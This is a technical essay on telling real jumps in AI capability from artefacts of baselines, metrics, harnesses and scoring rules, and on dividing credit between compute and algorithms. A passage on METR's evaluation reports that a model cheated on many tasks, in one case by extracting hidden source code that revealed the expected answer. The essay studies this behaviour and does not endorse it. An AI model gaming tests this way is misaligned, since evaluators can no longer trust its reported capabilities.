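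In a staggered release, a company launches a product in different places at different times, so places that don't have it yet can serve as the comparison group. Ordinary difference-in-differences can give a wrong estimate in this setting. Suppose a chatbot reaches country A in year 1 and country B in year 2, and in each country it causes 1 extra crisis per 1,000 people in its first year and 2 in its second. Between years 1 and 2, crises rise by 1 per 1,000 in both countries. If the analyst uses A as the comparison for B, the estimated effect is zero, although the chatbot is harming people in both. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing only with places that don't have the product yet.

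Companies can do better still by choosing at random who gets a new version first, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o. That test measured approval, but a company could measure serious harms the same way if it could record them reliably and ethically. By conventional statistical standards, detecting a rise in the yearly risk of a crisis from 0.2% to 0.3% would require following about 39,000 people in each group for a year. Few academic trials could recruit that many, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

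## Establishing that a capability jump happened

Analysts who want to explain a capability jump first have to show that it happened, whereas nobody doubts that a chatbot user's crisis happened. Whether a rise in scores counts as a jump depends on the rise expected from the earlier trend, which can reasonably be estimated in several ways. Changes to a test can also raise scores when the models have hardly improved.

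### The baseline is a choice

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the benchmark's organisers report in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Whether Astra was a jump depends on how one measures the two rises. (The odds in the last row are the score divided by its distance from 100%.)

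| Measure of the rise | GPT-5.5 to Sol | Sol to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +7.4 | +54.9 |
| Ratio of scores | about 20 times | 8 times |
| Ratio of odds | about 21 times | about 20 times |

Astra's rise was far larger than the previous one in points, smaller as a ratio, and about the same in odds. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", which fits the comparison in points.

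A trend in ratios can't continue here, because a 20-fold increase from 7.8% would be 156%, which is above the maximum score. Scores on many tests rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, so against a baseline in points, almost any benchmark will show a jump halfway through its history. Odds account for the limits at 0% and 100%, so they are the most defensible of the three measures, and by that measure Astra was on trend. But two steps are hardly enough to establish a trend, and the models may not have been released at equal intervals.

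The size of the jump also depends on which earlier model Astra is compared with. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, the best rival score it mentions and 32.5 points below Astra's. Sol is the right baseline for asking what changed at OpenAI, and Opus 5 is the right one for asking how far the best score moved.

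Even with an agreed baseline, a measurement may be too imprecise to reveal a jump. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result "on-trend". If horizons double every six months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. A model half a year ahead of the trend could have produced the same result.

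### Finding a break without knowing where to look

*Change-point estimation* searches a series for the date at which its pattern changed. For a sudden step up from a straight trend, the equation is

y_t = a + bt + d × 1{t ≥ τ} + e_t

where a + bt is the baseline, τ is the date of the break and d is its size. To find a change of pace instead of a step, the analyst replaces the third term with g(t − τ) × 1{t ≥ τ}, where g is the extra gain per period. A computer fits the equation once for every possible τ and keeps the date that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors.

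Suppose the best score on a benchmark in eight successive quarters is 10, 12, 14, 16, 24, 26, 28 and 30. With no break, the sum of squared errors is 17.1. A break in quarter 5 reduces it to 0, with a step of 6 points and a steady gain of 2 points a quarter, while a break at any other date leaves at least 15.4. (Real scores are noisy, so the winning date rarely stands out this clearly.)

Using a single straight line through all eight scores as the baseline would hide this step. That line rises by 3.1 points a quarter and passes within 2.5 points of every score, so the series looks like steady progress. It fits well because the analyst used the later scores to draw it. A line through only the first four quarters predicts 18 for quarter 5, 6 points below the actual score of 24. But in quarter 5 nobody could yet know whether that score was a fluke, a lasting step or the start of faster growth,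 and every claim about the newest model has this problem.

Testing many dates for a jump also produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 40 dates at the usual 5% threshold, an average of two will pass even when nothing has changed.

The economists Felix Pretis and Moritz Schwarz extended the search to many series at once, for cases where neither the cause nor its date is given in advance. Koch, Naumann and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing agnostically detected large reductions in road CO2 emissions to policy mixes*, used this approach to ask what had reduced emissions from road transport in Europe. (Pretis and Schwarz were on the team.) The equation resembles the one for difference-in-differences:

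y_it = α_i + δ_t + βx_it + Σ_j Σ_s d_js × 1{i = j, t ≥ s} + ε_it

Here y is a country's emissions, x stands for its population and economic output, and the double sum allows every country j to have a break in every year s. With 15 countries and 23 years there were 345 possible breaks, too many to estimate together, so an algorithm removed all but the statistically significant ones. About 17 of the 345 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, compared with fewer than one at 0.1%. Koch and colleagues found ten falls in emissions, of 8% to 26%, and six of them passed the 0.1% threshold.

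Greek emissions visibly dropped around 2009, but the method found no break there because emissions fell in line with the shrinking Greek economy. The team looked for policies introduced at about the right time only after finding the breaks. Usually several policies fell within the margin of error, so the team credited a mix. Matching policies to breaks this way assumes that nothing else important happened in the same period and, like process tracing, can miss a cause that nobody listed.

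An analyst could use the same method on AI, with developers in place of countries and training compute in place of economic output. It would detect one developer pulling away from the rest, but if every developer improved in the same quarter, the term δ_t would absorb the improvement and the method would find nothing. An analyst looking for an industry-wide change, such as the apparent acceleration in 2024 of the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score from many benchmarks), therefore has to search within a single series, without a comparison group to rule out other explanations.

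### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its chance p of getting each step right doesn't depend on the others. Its chance of completing the task is then p²⁰. If p rises steadily from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%, the completion rate goes from 1% to 4%, 12% and 36%. On a chart of completion rates, the model would seem to gain the ability suddenly, even though its accuracy on each step improved at a constant rate. The rise matters to anyone who needs the task done, but it can be explained without a sudden breakthrough.

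Researchers have argued about such charts since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which smaller language models lack and which appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues. They argued that all-or-nothing metrics might make gradual improvement look sudden, since a continuous measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, often improves smoothly over the same range of models.

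Some later evidence supports the view that apparent capability jumps come from the choice of metric. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a large set of controlled training runs in which continuous measures made five well-known benchmarks "over 80% predictable" from models trained with 0.01% of the compute. However, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once a model's *pretraining loss*, its average error in predicting text, falls below a threshold. The threshold remained after switching to a continuous metric.

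*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that neither side had considered. Zhao's team trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested the copies on longer sums than those in the training data. Copies of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the copies fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing metric had not created them.

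A jump between two models may therefore be partly luck. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks as if the increase in size produced the ability. Zhao and colleagues note that repeating large training runs many times is too expensive, so nobody knows how much luck affects the biggest models.

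Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined language models of up to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run and earlier on average in larger models. They then copied the *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words a model draws on, from the model just after the change into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is experimental evidence that something inside the model had changed, at least for simple tasks in small models.

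A metric can hide a jump as well as create one. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that models often improve suddenly on particular kinds of example, but a smooth average over all examples hides these improvements.

By 2026 the usual conclusion was mixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric or the mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, while others are real transitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agrees that metrics explain only some cases, and leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

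### How the test set-up can create a jump

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations before they exceed the model's context limit. ARC Prize published both sets of scores on the day OpenAI launched Astra.

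| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, so the fair comparisons are within each row. There, ARC Prize tested the same model on the same benchmark at the same effort, so better training or easier puzzles can't explain the difference. This is close to an experiment, because the testers chose the harness and saw the outcome under both conditions. The comparison shows the effect of the harness as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of condensed conversations.

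The Next Web reports that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own coverage did the same. The two scores come from different harnesses. Of the 92-point gap, 37 points are the difference between Astra's two headline scores, and the other 55 are the difference between the two models in the Standard harness. The comparison also includes no earlier model, so it can't show how much OpenAI's models improved over time.

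Sol would probably also have gained from the richer harness. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised its score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but it explained the mechanism in enough detail for others to repeat the test. If Sol had scored about 38% on the official games too, the rise from Sol to Astra in the richer harness would be about 62 points, so the improvement between models looks large in either harness.

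Using one harness throughout doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models may work better with it than others. In the Standard harness, a model has to rely on its own notes, and ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact. Some of the 55 points may therefore reflect better note-taking rather than better puzzle-solving.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It defined cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

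| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts could therefore put the time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks.

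When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it would have solved the task without cheating. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which assumes the model would always have failed, while counting it as success assumes the model would always have succeeded. Discarding the attempts introduces selection bias if models cheat more on tasks they find hard. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

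Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. There was no jump by METR's usual rule, but an enormous one by the most generous rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but the judgement is not evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

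### Practice on the test, and corrected tests

A model that saw a test's questions during training may remember the answers. Practising similar questions can also raise its score sharply. Zhao and colleagues showed this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They took a small language model, reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU's own training questions. When those questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they couldn't answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% all of them scored around 25% or better. Guessing would also score 25%, so much of this rise came from learning how to take the test.

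A model that scores lower on newly written questions of equal difficulty may have memorised answers to the old ones. Testers can also compare scores on public and hidden questions, but a gap may only mean that the hidden ones are harder. Memorisation is the more likely explanation if a difference-in-differences comparison shows a wider gap for models trained after the questions became public than for models trained before.

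Correcting a faulty test can raise scores without any change in the models. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 problems have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 75% of those problems and 75% of the rest. It scores 60% on the faulty test and 75% on the corrected one. If testers run only new models on the corrected version, a chart that combines old and new scores will show a 15-point jump even if the new models are no better.

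### Checks for a claimed jump

Before anyone looks for the cause of a jump, the claim should pass these checks:

1. The analyst chose the baseline, including its scale, period and comparison models, without using the new score.
2. The old and new models took the same version of the test, with the same harness, effort and scoring rule.
3. The new score lies outside the range that the baseline predicts, after allowing for measurement error and for the number of dates and benchmarks searched.
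4. The jump also appears in a continuous measure, or in the success rate for each step.
5. It appears on questions that the developer could not have used in training.
6. It appears on other tests of the same ability, or persists in later models.

The old scores need checking as well as the new one. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five changed figures. One was Sol's score on a security benchmark, which had changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell. Measured as a ratio, Astra's improvement over Sol looks about twice as large with the lower figure.

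Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score does well on the second check if we compare 62.7% with 7.8%, but the sixth check is harder to meet. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 61 on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra gave false answers much less often than the earlier model on a knowledge test, but did worse on some other tests, including long-context reasoning. Investigators should therefore look first for causes that would help with unfamiliar puzzle games in particular, because a cause that improved everything would probably have raised the index too.

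## Dividing credit for capability among several causes

A rise in AI scores that passes these checks usually still has several possible causes. Between 2022 and 2025, developers greatly increased *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). They also made *algorithmic progress*, reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance through better algorithms or better data. How much each contributed to the improvement affects whether a company or country with few chips can catch up.

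### Shares of variation

*Variance decomposition* divides the observed spread of an outcome into shares credited to different factors. Statisticians measure the spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If a score Y equals β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + e, and the three parts are unrelated to one another, then

Var(Y) = β₁² Var(X₁) + β₂² Var(X₂) + Var(e)

and X₁ gets the share β₁² Var(X₁) / Var(Y). The share that all the measured factors explain together is R².

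Suppose a one-unit rise in either compute or data quality adds one point to a model's score, and nothing else affects the score. If compute has a variance of 4 across the models and data quality has a variance of 1, the total is 5, so compute gets 80% of the credit and data quality gets 20%. Now suppose a chip shortage narrows the differences in compute until its variance is also 1. Each factor then gets 50%, although their effects on the score haven't changed. If every developer used the same amount of compute, its share would be zero, even though training a model requires compute.

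In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (1974) called this kind of analysis "local" because the result depends on the population sampled. He was criticising people who treated a trait's *heritability*, the share of its variation that goes with genetic differences, as a measure of how little anyone could change it. A trait with a heritability of 100% can still respond to an environment that nobody in the population has experienced. Similarly, a small share of the credit for data quality could mean that data quality hardly matters, or that all the developers in the sample had data of similar quality.

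### Credit that depends on the order

The variance formula above also assumes that the factors are unrelated, which is rarely true in AI, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Suppose scores depend only on compute, but a model's release date has a correlation of 0.8 with compute. An analyst who enters compute into the regression first will attribute all the variation in scores to compute, while one who enters the date first will attribute 64% (0.8²) to the date and only the remaining 36% to compute.

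| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to release date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 100% | 0% |
| Date first | 36% | 64% |
| Average of the two | 68% | 32% |

The last row is the Shapley decomposition, the rule of averaging over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a joint venture among its members. For n factors, factor i gets

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

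Here S runs over every set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the R² of a regression that uses only those factors. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before factor i. The second bracket is the change in R² when factor i is added to S. With three factors, there are six orders to average over.

Shapley shares always add up to the total, and they don't depend on which factor the analyst listed first. But the release date in this example gets 32% of the credit even though it has no effect on scores. A regression with both factors would correctly give it a coefficient of zero. The date gets its share because it helps predict scores, which it does only because it helps predict compute.

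Some analysts instead fix the order in which causes are credited. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports how much faster people finished professional tasks with the help of newer language models. It credits 56% of the time saved to training compute and the other 44% to algorithmic progress. The paper likens this remainder to the Solow residual, economists' name for the growth that capital and labour don't explain. The remainder also includes users getting better at working with AI, which isn't usually considered algorithmic progress. If the models with more compute also had better algorithms, the 56% probably includes some of the benefit of those algorithms.

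### The scores of 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, carried out the most detailed decomposition of this kind for language models. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. After correcting the scores for guessing, they estimated

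ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

The left side is the *log-odds* of model i's score y_i, the natural logarithm of the odds used earlier for ARC-AGI-3. The right side has four components:

- β_c log₁₀(c_i) is the contribution of scaling, where c_i is the model's training compute.
- δ_t is a fixed effect for each of three periods, which Mertens and colleagues interpret as algorithmic progress that all developers share.
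- ν_j is a fixed effect for each developer, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε_i is whatever is left, which they attribute to the individual model, such as how its developer fine-tuned it.

The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing the other terms by β_c converts them into equivalent changes in compute. The fixed effect is 0.692 higher for the last period than for the first, so a developer in the first period would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to match the performance of a similar model in the last.

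By the same conversion, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. Among the ten major developers, after adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

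Some of these estimates are unreliable. The fixed effect is slightly higher for the middle period (0.702) than for the last, more likely because the mix of models changed or the other terms absorbed some of the progress than because shared progress stopped around the middle of 2024. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from major developers, the factor of 7.5 fell to about 2.2, and the underlying coefficient was not statistically significant.

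The estimate of OpenAI's secret sauce is very imprecise. Its coefficient implies an efficiency about ten times that of small developers, but the approximate 95% range runs from 0.2 to more than 500 times, even if we treat β_c as exact. The estimated efficiency of developers that make small models may also reflect someone else's compute, because a small model can learn from the answers of a larger "teacher" model, and the formula for the small model's compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises a similar concern about this kind of training and about text generated by other models.

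The Shapley decomposition attributes 32% of the variation in log-odds across the 809 models to compute. Periods and developers together account for about 21%, and the remaining 47% is unexplained. Mertens and colleagues attribute that 47% to the individual models, but it also includes any errors in the compute figures and scores.

### Two different shares for compute

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models, the highest-scoring ones. This figure and the 32% can both be right, because the 32% is a share of the differences among 809 models, most of them far from the frontier, while the 80% to 90% is a share of the log-odds of one top model at a time.

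Compute gets a low share of the credit among the 809 models partly because of how the sample was built. Many entries are versions of the same *base model*, fine-tuned by different people. Mertens and colleagues found the training data size for 211 base models, which account for 770 of the entries on their main source, a public leaderboard. When they had no separate figure for a fine-tuned version, they used its base model's figure. Compute can't explain why two versions with the same recorded compute have different scores, so each extra version tends to lower compute's share.

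The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 10^23.9 FLOP, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 10^27.6. That is a 5,000-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold for shared progress. The middle column below breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 by cause. The last column compares the first model to score at least 15% with a later, much smaller one that also did. All figures are rounded changes in log-odds.

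| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. In the last column, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, so shared progress and the developer account for all of the gain. Both columns come from the same regression with the same coefficients. Whether people emphasise compute or algorithms will depend on whether they ask why the best models improved or why good models came to need less compute.

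The "80% to 90%" figure comes from a less natural calculation. Mertens and colleagues add up the components of a single model's log-odds and find that scaling makes up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. But these shares depend on the level of compute from which scaling is counted. The published coefficients reproduce 77% and 88% if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, while starting at 10^21 would give 62% and 84%. The changes in the table don't depend on a starting point, so they are better evidence.

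The regression predicts that GPT-4.5 would have scored about 73% instead of 84.6% without the 7.5-fold shared progress, which suggests that causes other than scale also matter at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the research group behind the study, describes the 80% to 90% as "explained by scale alone", which readers could easily mistake for a claim that other causes hardly matter there.

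The comparison also starts below the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period. It was much stronger than Llama 2 70B and almost certainly used more compute. Starting from GPT-4 would therefore reduce both the improvement to explain and the growth in compute.

### How much compute the closed models used

Companies such as OpenAI rarely publish the training compute of their models. Mertens and colleagues estimate it as 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) × the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) in training. For 16 closed models, they took both numbers from LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table*, whose figures for such models are outside estimates. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain but used them to avoid leaving out important frontier models.

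A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its weights on each token, and only those add to the compute. The *Models Table* counts all the weights, so the formula systematically overestimates these models' compute. If a model uses a tenth of its weights at a time, the estimate is ten times too large.

GPT-4.5 matters most because the 5,000-fold growth depends on it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second in a number format commonly used for training, and developers often achieve around 30% of that. At that rate, training would have used between 0.9 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The study's figure of 10^27.6 is roughly 10 to 40 times higher. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would reach only about a third of it.

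If Epoch AI's range is right, frontier compute grew about 120-fold to 540-fold. With β_c unchanged, scaling would then account for 64% to 85% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, instead of 115%. Compute would still be the largest single contributor.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models and report that scaling was still the main source of frontier progress. This check is weaker than it sounds, partly because the published figures for DeepSeek V3, the best remaining model, are inconsistent. The components sum to 1.2, but the stated total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply 1.8. DeepSeek V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of its nearly 700 billion weights on each token. The study's compute estimate of 10^25.8 FLOP is about what the formula gives for all the weights and the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek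 reported. Counting only the weights used on each token makes the estimate nearly 20 times smaller. Scaling would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement, although correcting every model of this type would also change β_c.

The study leaves out ten *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had recorded how much compute they used while doing so. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. The data also end in March 2025, after which the trend toward ever larger training runs stopped, at least for a time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, though OpenAI probably used more in total once experiments are included.

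### An earlier case from image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had already used the Shapley formula to explain progress on ImageNet, a large test of image classification. They fitted a curve to data on 124 models to predict accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, which they used as a proxy for algorithms.

They then applied the formula to pairs of models instead of to R². In their version, v(S) is the accuracy the curve predicts if the factors in S take the newer model's values and the others keep the older model's. These are three of the eleven pairs:

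| Older model | Newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute were about equally important overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more later. The share credited to algorithms ranges from 25% to 71% across pairs of models, although every pair uses the same fitted curve. The share varies because the amount each factor changed between the two models differs from pair to pair, as in the example with variances of 4 and 1.

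The year is also an imperfect proxy for algorithmic progress, because it reflects anything else that improved steadily. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, but their 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 months. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too little data to test whether the rate changed.

They repeated the decomposition in log-odds and the shares hardly moved. For AlexNet to ViT-e, the share for algorithms went from 41.6% to 40.2%. This makes it less likely that the scale produced their result, but the choice of scale can matter much more when the outcome changes by a larger factor. (Ho and colleagues later used Shapley shares for language models.)

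### When causes multiply

Lewontin's second objection concerns causes that work together. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin writes, it would be "absurd" to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober also argued that dividing responsibility for a single outcome makes sense only when the causes combine in the right way, such as when their effects add.

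Compute and algorithms may depend on each other to produce capability. Suppose a system's output equals compute times algorithm quality, and both start at 1. If compute rises 100-fold and algorithm quality 10-fold, output rises from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999.

| Order | Gain credited to compute | Gain credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 99 | 900 |
| Algorithms first | 990 | 9 |
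| Average of the two | 544.5 (54.5%) | 454.5 (45.5%) |

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition. Compute adds 2 (since 100 is 10²) and algorithms add 1, whichever comes first, so compute gets two thirds of the credit and algorithms get one third. Compute's share for the same history is therefore either 54.5% or 66.7%, depending on the scale, and the Shapley formula doesn't specify which scale to use.

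The but-for question avoids this problem. Without the growth in compute, output would have reached 10, and without the better algorithms it would have reached 100. Compute was therefore necessary for 99% of the gain and algorithms for 90%. These add up to 189% because most of the gain needed both, like the shutdowns that each needed two faults.

Interaction can also make a policy backfire. Suppose one developer has 1 unit of compute and a skill of 3, while another has 3 units and a skill of 1. Both produce 3, but if a government gives each 2 units of compute, they produce 6 and 2. Lewontin makes the same point about genes and environments, that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's critique and calls analysis of variance "ill-suited" to measuring the strength of causes.

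Mertens and colleagues use logarithms to handle multiplication. Their equation assumes that ten times as much compute adds the same amount to the log-odds for every developer, in every period and at every size. They found no statistically significant change in the effect of compute over time. But the estimated slope rose by 0.16 (approximate 95% range −0.22 to +0.54) from a starting value of 0.64 by the last period, so the data are consistent with no change and also with a rise of more than 80%.

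Compute seems to have a smaller effect among larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the smaller models and by 0.47 among the larger ones. If 0.47 applied to the whole increase from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. The effect may really depend on size, but errors in the compute figures might also explain some of the difference, because random errors flatten a slope and the figures for the largest models are the least reliable.

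Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that it doesn't, because there isn't enough data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 came from innovations that save more compute at larger scales. If so, some of the credit belongs to compute and algorithms jointly, and any way of dividing that credit between them is a convention.

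### In defence of shares

A defender of these shares can reply that the question is historical, so the shares should depend on what actually varied. Someone who asks why GPT-4.5 beat Llama 2 70B wants to know what changed between them. If compute grew 5,000-fold and algorithms improved 7.5-fold, it is sensible to give compute more of the credit, even if equal improvements in each would have helped equally. Lewontin's complaint applies to people who treat the shares as permanent facts about compute and algorithms.

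The choice of scale isn't arbitrary either. Researchers have found in many training runs that a model's error falls regularly each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, which is a reason to use logarithms whatever one's view about credit. If effects add on that scale, each cause's contribution to a change like the one from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is the same whatever order the causes are considered in, so the analyst doesn't need to average over orders. Lewontin himself accepts that analysis of variance can recover real causal relationships when effects add. But he warns that interactions tend to look small when the sample covers only a narrow range of conditions, so a test that finds none is only weak evidence that they are absent in models much larger than those in the data.

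I think this defence succeeds for history when the effects are roughly additive and the measurements are good.

A cause's share of past progress isn't enough for a forecast, which needs the size of each effect. Suppose that over some future period compute grows only 10-fold while shared progress again amounts to a factor of 7.5. With the coefficients from Mertens and colleagues, compute would add 0.79 to the log-odds and shared progress would add 0.69. Compute's share of the two would then be 53%, although neither cause had changed in strength.

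Even this forecast assumes that 0.79 is the effect of compute. Developers probably save their largest training runs for designs that did well in small tests. A regression would then attribute some of the benefit of good design to compute, and no way of averaging over orders would remove the error.

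## Estimating the effects of compute and algorithms by regression

Researchers who estimate the separate effects of compute and algorithms usually express algorithmic progress as a factor per year. If the factor is 3, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimate that most later work builds on or disputes.

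### A scaling law with the calendar added

Ho and colleagues analysed test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The outcome is a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next token of a standard text. They started from a *scaling law*, an equation for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, which Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to controlled training runs in 2022:

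L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

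This law describes models that share the same algorithms. To allow for better algorithms, Ho and colleagues assumed that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors:

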